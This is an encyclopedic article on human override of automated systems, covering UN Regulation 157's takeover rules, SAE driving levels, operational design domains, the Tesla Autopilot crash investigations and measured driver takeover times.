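# Human override and the operating envelope of automated systems

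## What it means to share control with an automated system

Engineers design an automated system, such as an autopilot, a chemical-plant controller or a self-driving car, to work safely within a stated range of speeds, loads, weather or traffic. That range is its operating envelope. When conditions fall outside the envelope, or the system makes an error inside it, a person or a backup function has to take control. Human override is the means by which a person's input takes priority over the machine's. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and most of its evidence comes from aviation and road driving.

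A car is steering and braking itself on a motorway at 130 km/h while the driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. A road crew has closed one lane around the next bend and painted temporary lines beside the old ones. *The road to automated driving* (Martens and van den Beukel, 2013) lists this among the conditions in which automated lane keeping may fail, because the system steers by detecting road markings and now detects several close together. The roadworks are outside this car's operational design domain (ODD), the engineers' term for the operating envelope of a driving automation system.

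The car issues a takeover request by sounding an alarm and displaying a demand that the driver take control. A takeover occurs if the driver assumes the whole driving task. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first control action, though studies differ on which action counts. It has to fit inside the time budget, which runs from when the problem becomes detectable to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 36 metres every second.

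An override is more limited than a takeover. When a driver brakes because a van ahead is swerving, the driver's input takes priority, but the system stays active and continues to steer and handle the rest of the task. If the driver has fallen asleep and does neither, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing and stopping by itself, on the hard shoulder if it can get there. The manoeuvre ends in a stable state called the minimal risk condition, or "mitigated risk condition" in the UN's 2026 rules.

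### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 was the first international approval rule for cars that drive themselves in their lane, a technology termed an Automated Lane Keeping System in the regulation. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the regulation in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which has it audited and tested, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

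The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited use to traffic jams. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h and added provisions for automatic lane changes. Once active, the system must perform the whole driving task and manage all situations, including failures. It must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The driver can override it at any time.

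The regulation requires the car to "manage all situations", but it also lists many situations in which the car hands the task back to the driver. These provisions are consistent if requesting a takeover counts as managing the situation. The regulation calls such a request a "transition demand" and divides the events that prompt one into two kinds. Planned events, such as a motorway exit, are known when the driver switches the system on. Unplanned events, such as road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, are not known in advance but are very likely to happen at some point. During a transition demand, the car must keep driving safely and blank any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else. If the driver fails to resume control, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

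No handover is possible for some hazards. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one where braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer avoid the crash. The system then performs an emergency manoeuvre by itself, braking or swerving. For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent about 130 metres away (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration).

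### Supervisory, traded and shared control

In supervisory control, a person sets the goal, a computer carries it out, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer closely associated with the idea, lists monitoring as the supervisor's third task, after planning the automatic operation and programming the computer. Martens and van den Beukel regard supervising as harder than driving. It involves more mental work and less physical work, so long stretches of low arousal end in sudden stress when something goes wrong.

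Supervision does not determine how the person and the computer divide the work over time. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, distinguishes shared control from traded control, and the field still uses these terms. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, as when a steering wheel applies a gentle torque towards the lane centre while the driver also steers. In traded control, they work on the task at different times and control passes between them, as in the motorway car.

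In everyday use, "sharing control" covers both shared and traded control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) complain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that specialists use the phrase loosely too. Under their stricter definition, a warning light does not count as shared control, because the driver alone decides and acts. Nor does a computer that stabilises a military aircraft no human could fly unaided, because the pilot and the computer are doing different tasks. One car can combine shared and traded control, as when a driver with a torque-guided wheel and adaptive cruise control shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

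Control can also pass to the machine without the driver's consent. Automatic emergency braking switches itself on and overrides the driver, and de Winter and colleagues class it as traded control. A related function in aviation, envelope protection, automatically stops or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits.

The three engineers had debated in front of students for ten years whether shared or traded control is better for driving, with Abbink arguing for shared control and a co-author for traded. They settled on a compromise in which traded control works better in simple environments, such as a motorway without roadworks, and shared control works better in moderately complex ones. The compromise rests mostly on argument, since by their own account only a few studies have compared the two directly.

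### Levels and stages of automation

Early writers on the division of labour drew up lists of what people do better (exercising judgement, reasoning inductively) and what machines do better (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly). Many people also assumed that a system was either automated or it wasn't. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their ten levels to counter that assumption. The version that most authors reproduce is a shortened one from 2000:

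1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
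9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time, so a slow or absent person no longer holds it up.

The shortened list comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). They also recognised that one number cannot describe a whole system, so they split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A lane-departure warning detects the markings and computes the drift, so it is highly automated in the first two stages. It is hardly automated in the other two, because the driver decides what to do and steers. The motorway car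 is highly automated in all four stages until it reaches the roadworks.

Critics faulted the 1978 levels for giving designers no guidance. Sheridan replies in his book that the original report was never intended to give any. Parasuraman and colleagues did intend their 2000 model as guidance, offering it as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. Whether it works as one is in dispute. In a published exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions diverge from observations of real operations. The levels and stages are most safely used to describe who does what, and are a poor basis for predicting how well a person will cope.

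### The SAE driving levels

The standard scale for road vehicles is in J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. The levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who is the fallback when the system cannot continue.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
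| 0, no automation | Driver (the car may warn or briefly intervene) | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of them, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System, within its ODD | System | Driver, on request |
| 4, high | System, within its ODD | System | System |
| 5, full | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

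The largest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. The car may move identically at both levels, but a Level 2 driver supervises it and must notice trouble unprompted, while a Level 3 driver may look away and must respond to a takeover request. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) note in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* that only Levels 4 and 5 free the driver from having to be ready to take control at all times. Engineers usually put cars covered by Regulation 157 at Level 3, although the minimal risk manoeuvre also provides a machine fallback if the driver does not respond.

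A level applies to a function in use, so one car can be at Level 3 on the motorway and at Level 2 on the road home. These are different modes, which are states in which the same input or situation produces different behaviour. Mode confusion occurs when a driver believes the car is in one mode but it is in another.

Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward; Contrasting driving automation and aviation automation*, object that the SAE levels define the technology but give no guidance on what the driver may and may not do. Airline crews do have such guidance, because a commercial cockpit has a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has set out the duties of each. Banks and Stanton had earlier proposed three roles for car drivers: driver driving, driver monitoring and driver not driving. Their objection is slightly overstated, since the scale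 does assign responsibility for the fallback at every level, but the scale gives a Level 3 driver little idea of how ready to be to take over.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is the condition in which neither the person nor the machine is keeping the system within safe limits. Aviation accident investigators use a narrower category, "loss of control in flight", for events in which a crew loses control of an airborne aircraft or the aircraft departs from its intended flight path. This includes stalls, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Investigators have a separate category for crews who unknowingly fly a controllable aircraft into a hillside. The general definition covers both categories, because in both cases nobody was keeping the aircraft within safe limits.

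Air France Flight 447 fits both the narrow category and the wide one. Banks and colleagues recount that in 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. Trained pilots were at the controls but did not manage to fly the aircraft themselves, and it stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. French investigators pointed to the crew's poor awareness of the situation and their failure to find and follow the right procedures. Paul Salmon and colleagues disputed that explanation in 2016, arguing that awareness was lost across the crew, cockpit and aircraft systems together.

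### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic explanation of why it may not be enough. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

1. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection for which designers may have provided little support.
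2. Those tasks come down to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation. Something is probably wrong with the process already, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload than average.
4. Skill depends on practice, and the automation has removed the practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. (De Winter and colleagues call the experimental evidence for this premise scarce.)
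5. Good decisions also depend on knowing what the process has been doing lately. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone summoned by an alarm has no such interval and acts on minimal information.
6. Monitoring does not fill the gap, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Nor can they check, in real time, a computer that weighs more factors than they can and does it faster.

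Automation leaves the operator with a job that, in Bainbridge's view, only someone already in control of the process could do. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need the operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Premise 4 fits the motorway car less well, because its driver still drives by hand on other roads and may lose little skill. Premise 5 applies fully, because a driver looking up from a film has only seconds to notice the lane closure, the cars alongside and the new speed limit, whereas a plant operator might have minutes to work out what is happening.

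Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take Bainbridge's "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, and they criticize their own discipline on those grounds for its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. Bainbridge's claim was somewhat weaker. She wrote that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" problems with the operator, and concluded that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties. The six steps do not imply that an automated plant or car has more accidents overall. If the machine handles ordinary driving much better than people do, total accidents can fall even while people handle the remaining emergencies worse than before.

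Bainbridge also identified cases where the trouble can be avoided. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down, so that no one needs to take over in a hurry. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Where no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. The hard cases are processes that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft's flight, so someone must stabilise them. A car on a motorway falls in between, because it can stop within seconds but is a hazard to the traffic behind it if it stops in a live lane.

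## Writing down where the system may operate

A car approaching roadworks can request a takeover in good time only if its engineers listed roadworks as a limit on where it may operate and gave it a way to detect them. Writing the operational design domain (ODD) therefore comes before any work on overrides or handovers. An assessor also needs the document, because no test can show that a car stays within unstated limits.

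The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for this task, ISO 34503, in 2023. Its draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), lists conditions in a hierarchy and gives rules for setting limits on them. It applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, since a Level 5 car would have no such limits.

### The procedure

The draft has no numbered procedure, but its requirements amount to six steps.

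1. List the attributes. The draft sorts them into scenery elements (fixed things such as road type, lane layout, junctions and temporary road structures), environmental conditions (rain, snow, wind, temperature, light, airborne particles and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location does not change.
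2. Set a limit for each attribute, with an objective measurement. Anyone who permits a broad attribute also permits everything under it, so "rain" includes a cloudburst. If the car copes only with light rain, the ODD has to specify less than 2.5 mm per hour.
3. Set combined limits. In the draft's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include time, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.
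4. Decide how the car will sense each attribute. While driving, it needs near real-time values to compare with the limits. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring instead.
5. Add a margin for measurement error and for the time a response takes. The draft calls for the car to forecast an approaching boundary with a sufficient "time buffer", and leaves the size of the buffer to the designer.
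6. State what happens at exit. The car can request a takeover, begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, or switch to a degraded mode with lower performance.

Testing then has to cover operation inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to switch on.

For the motorway car, part of the result might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Limit | How the car senses it | Margin | At the limit |
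|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with a central barrier | Satellite position and map | Boundary set 1 km before the barrier ends | Takeover request |
| Roadworks | None | Map updates; camera reading signs | First warning sign counts as the boundary | Takeover request |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm per hour | Rain sensor | Car responds at 2.0 mm per hour | Lower speed, then takeover request |
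| Forward detection range | 150 m at 130 km/h | Continuous self-check | 10% subtracted from the measured range | Lower speed |

The roadworks row is the hardest to get right. A camera that confuses temporary lines with permanent ones may also fail to detect the roadworks, and the map may not be updated until after work has begun. Fog and heavy rain cause a similar problem because they degrade the sensors that are supposed to detect them. A designer would want a second source of information about any condition that can disable the first source.

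### Limits, places and current conditions

Engineers sometimes use "ODD" for the limits, for the place where the car will drive, and for the conditions around it at a given moment. The ISO draft has separate names for the last two. The target operational domain is the set of real-world conditions the car may encounter where it is deployed, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it now.

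Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, expresses most of these distinctions as sets. Suppose that only two attributes matter: road type, which can be motorway, regional or rural, and whether pedestrians are present. The operational domain is the set of all six combinations. An ODD is the subset in which one particular car can drive safely. The ODD specification is the finite list of statements that picks out the subset, and Shakeri's example has three:

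(road type = motorway) AND (pedestrians = false) AND (speed < 60 km/h)

The current operational domain is the list of values the sensors measure at the car's present time and position. Monitoring the ODD means checking whether those values make the whole specification true. If any statement becomes false, the car has left its ODD. When the motorway car comes round the bend, the value for roadworks changes, while the road type, the weather and the speed stay within their limits.

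Where the car will be deployed does not affect that check, but it matters to the assessor. A motorway network has roadworks even if the ODD excludes them, so comparing the two shows roughly how often the car will have to hand back control. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a car may meet, so the car needs a fallback for when it leaves the ODD.

Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" in the standards. The list of attributes describes roads in general, whereas an ODD belongs to one design and changes whenever the engineers change a sensor. This distinction matters in practice because two cars can share ISO's list and have very different limits.

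A more serious difficulty is how to treat conditions that the specification never mentions. Shakeri's basic rule, the "permissive assumption", allows every value of an unmentioned attribute, so a specification that omits smoke permits driving through smoke. This keeps the logic simple, but it is the riskier default for a safety document because the document then permits any condition its author overlooked. Shakeri acknowledges that stricter rules are possible and leaves them to other work.

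It also leaves conditional and time-dependent statements for later. The grammar can already express a simple conditional limit, such as ISO's rain rule, as NOT (raining AND speed above 40 km/h). It cannot express the two-minute allowance for heavy rain, because each statement is true or false at a single moment. Measurement error is also unresolved. The formula tests the values that the sensors report, so a car with a faulty reading can satisfy its specification while outside its ODD. The margin in step 5 is meant to cover this.

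### The aircraft flight envelope

The flight envelope in aviation is an older version of the same idea. It is the range of airspeed, altitude and load factor (lift divided by weight) within which an aircraft can fly without stalling or overstressing its structure. These limits also interact. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wings must produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight. Stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so the aircraft stalls at a speed about 41% higher than in straight and level flight.

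A flight envelope sets limits on physical quantities, and onboard instruments measure these quantities or the values needed to calculate them. Pressure probes give airspeed and altitude, and accelerometers give the load. A computer can compare those numbers with the limits many times a second, which makes automatic envelope protection practical.

Speed and braking distance are the parts of a car's operational design domain (ODD) that most resemble a flight envelope, because they are physical quantities. Even physical measurements can fail, as they did when ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447. Other parts of an ODD are categories, such as "roadworks", which a computer has to infer from images, signs and maps. The list of categories has no obvious end, since a road can contain a fallen ladder, a flooded lane or a police officer directing traffic. Aircraft also have operating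 limits outside the flight envelope, such as the maximum crosswind for automatic landing, and these are closer to a car's ODD.

### Regulation 157 as a written envelope

UN Regulation 157 turns part of the operating envelope into conditions for switching the system on. The United Nations text requires a deliberate action by the driver and all of the following:

- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened;
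- the driver is available to take over;
- no failure affects the system's safe operation;
- the recorder that logs exchanges of control is working;
- environmental and infrastructural conditions allow operation;
- the system has passed its self-check;
- the road excludes pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical separation between directions of traffic.

If a condition lapses during the drive, the car must request a takeover immediately, unless the regulation specifies something else for that case.

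Only two of the seven conditions describe the world outside the car, and the others concern the driver and the equipment. ISO keeps the driver's role out of the ODD, so the regulation's list is better understood as a wider operating envelope that contains the ODD.

The road condition is specific enough for an assessor to check, but the weather condition contains no number. Instead, the manufacturer must describe the ODD in the approval documents, under headings that include speed, road type, country, environment and road conditions. It must also explain how the car will detect and compensate for anything that shortens its detection range, for example by refusing to switch on, handing back control or slowing down. Two approved cars can therefore have different rain limits, so a driver who changes cars cannot assume the new one will cope with the same weather.

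The regulation distinguishes three speeds. The specified maximum speed is the limit the manufacturer declares for optimum conditions. The maximum operational speed is the limit the system selects for the current environment and state of its sensors. The present speed is the speed the system selects because of traffic. A car with a specified maximum of 130 km/h might have a maximum operational speed of 90 km/h in rain and a present speed of 70 km/h behind a lorry.

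A manufacturer may declare a specified maximum speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, which it performs when nobody takes over.

### Calculating the speed limit from the detection range

At its maximum operational speed, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) needs 18 m plus 130 m, or about 148 m.

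The 0.5 seconds is an illustrative assumption. The 5 m/s² comes from the regulation, whose minimum detection ranges are close to the formula's results except at 60 km/h:

| Speed | Formula, t = 0.5 s | Regulation's minimum range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 75 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 90 m |
| 110 km/h | 109 m | 110 m |
| 120 km/h | 128 m | 130 m |
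| 130 km/h | 148 m | 150 m |

The minimum ranges let the car detect a stationary obstacle early enough to stop without an emergency manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the required range of 150 m leaves about half a second before the risk of collision becomes imminent.

Suppose, for illustration, that rain cuts the detection range to 80 m. Solving the formula for v gives 25.9 m/s, or about 93 km/h, and interpolating between the regulation's figures gives the same answer. If the car kept going at 130 km/h and braked at 5 m/s² when it detected a stopped vehicle, it would hit the vehicle at about 94 km/h.

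The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If the true range might be 10% shorter than the measured one, the designer should use 72 m, which lowers the maximum speed to 88 km/h. If rain reduces the achievable deceleration to 3 m/s², the maximum speed with 80 m of range is about 74 km/h. Because a car cannot achieve 5 m/s² on slippery roads, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual deceleration capability as well as its actual range.

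The regulation defines the range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, after allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. As part of its self-checks, the car must confirm that it has detected something at least as far away as the declared range, for example at least once after the vehicle starts.

Some conditions stay outside their limits even when the car slows down. Before an ordinary lane change, the car must leave enough room for a faster vehicle to come up behind without having to brake harder than 3 m/s² or coming closer than the distance the automated car travels in one second. If the car detects no such vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

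On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the regulation's figures (with a 0.4-second delay before the other driver brakes) imply that a car doing 130 km/h needs about 51 m clear behind it to change lanes. If the car slows to 93 km/h because of rain, it needs about 91 m, and the rain may also shorten its view behind. A speed that is safe for keeping in lane can therefore be too low for changing lanes, so the engineers have to write a separate envelope for each manoeuvre.

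The World Forum has since narrowed where the system may make ordinary lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), it adopted an amendment restricting them to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. All 37 parties present voted in favour.

### Limits that appear only in the manual

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) hit a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The Tesla's driver, who died, had been using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a Level 2 combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, divides the limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the car imposed automatically, and soft constraints, which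 Tesla gave as cautions on the screen and in the owner's manual.

The seat belt was a hard constraint, since Autopilot would not start unless the driver had fastened it. Road type was a soft constraint. Tesla wrote in the manual that the automatic steering was for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". The road near Williston had a central median but also junctions where traffic could cross.

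The car did have data on road types. Its software classed this road as "preferred" and would have allowed a cruising speed of up to 90 mph. Tesla used the classification to cap the speed, but not to stop the driver from switching Autopilot on. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. It never identified the truck as an obstacle.

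A similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, also in Florida. A Tesla Model 3 doing 69 mph (111 km/h) struck a semitrailer crossing the highway and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* counts 34 side roads and private driveways along the surrounding five miles. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but the firmware let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

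The limit on cross traffic had a technical basis. Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic. The driver had switched on the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first warning would have come only after about 25 seconds without such force.

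The NTSB's account of the causes changed between the two reports. In both, it named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. For Williston, it added that Autopilot's design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system contrary to the manufacturer's guidance. For Delray Beach, it named two contributing causes: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and the failure of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to develop a way of verifying such limits.

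After Williston, the board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to keep Level 2 systems within the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a method for checking those safeguards. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop one and would act if it found a safety defect. Both recommendations were still open when the board published the Delray Beach report in January 2020. The board rated the other five manufacturers' responses as acceptable and NHTSA's as unacceptable. Tesla had not formally replied.

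Tesla did give its view during the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, where the NTSB again listed the assessment of ODD risks as a safety issue. Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems under SAE's J3016, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. It said Autopilot could be used safely on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

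The argument has some merit, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road everywhere and ISO aims its own standard mainly at Levels 3 and 4. But the J3016 definition, as Shakeri quotes it, covers the operating conditions of any "driving automation system or feature thereof", with no exception for Level 2, and Tesla had itself published such conditions. Tesla's proviso also depends on drivers being attentive, and in both crashes they were not. The NTSB cites its own investigations and other research as evidence that drivers monitor automation poorly.

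Two crashes are too few to show how often drivers use Autopilot outside its design conditions, or how many deaths a hard limit would prevent. A check on road type would have kept the system off on both roads. It might not have prevented either collision, because a truck driver failed to give way each time and an inattentive driver can also crash a car without automation. The case for enforcement is strongest when, as in these crashes, the manufacturer has already defined the limit and the car can already detect it. According to the NTSB, Level 2 systems could by 2020 determine the type of road and whether it met their design conditions.

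### The cost of a narrow envelope

Enforced limits make a system less useful, because it won't switch on, or hands back control, whenever conditions fall outside them. S&P Global, a market-analysis firm, reported in April 2026 that the first Level 3 systems sold in Germany had worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h, until manufacturers recently raised the speeds. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and deactivated regularly. Mercedes-Benz's system, Drive Pilot, later reached 95 km/h in Germany, well below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows.

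BMW is discontinuing its eyes-off system, Personal Pilot, with the 2026 update of the 7 Series. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, and that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. S&P Global describes Mercedes-Benz as having made a similar decision, but says only that the company is "expected" to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing high cost, complex validation and limited consumer interest.

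It is unclear how much narrow limits contributed to this retreat. Level 3 cars also need expensive sensors and computers, and S&P Global stresses that the manufacturer is liable while the system is driving. National law restricts the market further, because drivers can use the systems only in countries that have adopted the UN rules into their own law, and only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. These causes reinforce one another, since liability gives a manufacturer a reason to keep the limits narrow.

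Manufacturers are moving instead to Level 2+, which allows hands-free driving in some countries but leaves the driver responsible. BMW's version drives hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h and costs far less than Personal Pilot did. S&P Global forecasts that Level 2+ will grow much faster than Level 3 up to 2030, although it expects cheaper sensors and better computers to make later Level 3 systems more viable. Drivers can use Level 2+ on more roads and at a wider range of speeds, but they have to watch the road the whole time.

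## Working out whether a person can intervene in time

The detection range that UN Regulation 157 requires at 130 km/h gives an automated car about half a second to spare before it has to brake. That may be enough for a computer. If a person has to do the braking, several more delays come first, and the designer has to check that they all fit inside the time budget:

detection + alert + perception + decision + action + machine response ≤ time budget

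| Term | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors pick up the hazard and software recognises it | Car's log, compared with the moment the hazard came into range |
| Alert | The car issues a takeover request | Car's log |
| Perception | The driver looks up and takes in the road | Eye tracker: first glance away from the task, eyes reaching the road |
| Decision | The driver works out what is wrong and chooses a response | Indirectly, from mirror checks and the gap between looking and acting |
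| Action | Hands and feet return to the controls, and the driver brakes or steers | Sensors on the wheel and pedals |
| Machine response | Brake pressure builds up, or the car starts to turn | Deceleration or change of direction after the driver's input |

The three human terms overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe similar stages in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, but note that researchers most often measure the total, called the takeover time.

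Researchers also use different endpoints for takeover time. The international definition ends it at the start of manual driving, which Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found was interpreted in two ways. Some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The deliberate input is the more useful endpoint for this test because resting hands on the wheel does not slow the car.

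The time budget needs similar care. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives

budget = D/v − v/(2a)

where D is the detection distance, and v and a are again speed and deceleration. The first term is the time to reach the obstacle at constant speed, and the second is the braking distance converted into time at that speed. Experimenters often quote a budget that runs from the takeover request to the collision, without subtracting the braking. Seven seconds is a common choice. At 130 km/h, a driver with seven seconds to a collision has only 3.4 seconds in which to start braking at 5 m/s², or 4.7 seconds at 8 m/s².

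### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues repeat the figures in their review of 100 articles but call the 520 group averages "takeover cases". Individual drivers' times varied more widely than these averages.

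Much of the range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. The 19.79-second figure came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where little else differed.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
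|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
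| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

They found no consistent effect of age, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, which gives an estimate for the motorway car. Its driver is watching a film on the dashboard screen, hears an audible request in an urgent situation and has to allow for other traffic. The model predicts a mean takeover time of 2.6 seconds. The coefficients imply about 3.3 seconds if the driver were holding a tablet instead. Both figures are averages, and many drivers would take longer.

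These numbers are harder to use because they depend on the time budget. Drivers who have more time take longer to act because they first check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues explain this by drawing on research on ordinary braking, which distinguishes how fast a driver can respond from how fast the driver sees a need to respond. A slow response in an unhurried experiment therefore does not prove that the driver could not have responded faster.

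That caution applies to the widest range of takeover times in the literature, 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, reported in Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). The study's 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and they resumed control under no time pressure. They were 20 to 52 years old and travelled at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Those who were reading took longer to resume control, and their times varied more. In a University of Southampton press release about the study, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

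The same paper reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that drivers with three seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, whereas those with seven seconds took 3.04. A designer cannot assume that drivers will respond as quickly when the car gives them longer as they do in urgent experiments. Similarly, 25.7 seconds is not a good estimate of how long a driver who is reading would take to respond to an obstacle straight ahead. The evidence on urgent takeovers is more relevant to collisions, and the evidence on unhurried ones is more relevant to planned events such as motorway exits.

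Some features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants drove under several conditions, and people take over about a second faster the second time, whereas an owner may go months between takeover requests. The averages also usually excluded drivers who failed to respond, because those drivers had no takeover time to record.

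### Simulator and road results

Test drivers on real roads seem to take over much faster. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate from it an average of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the mainly simulated studies.

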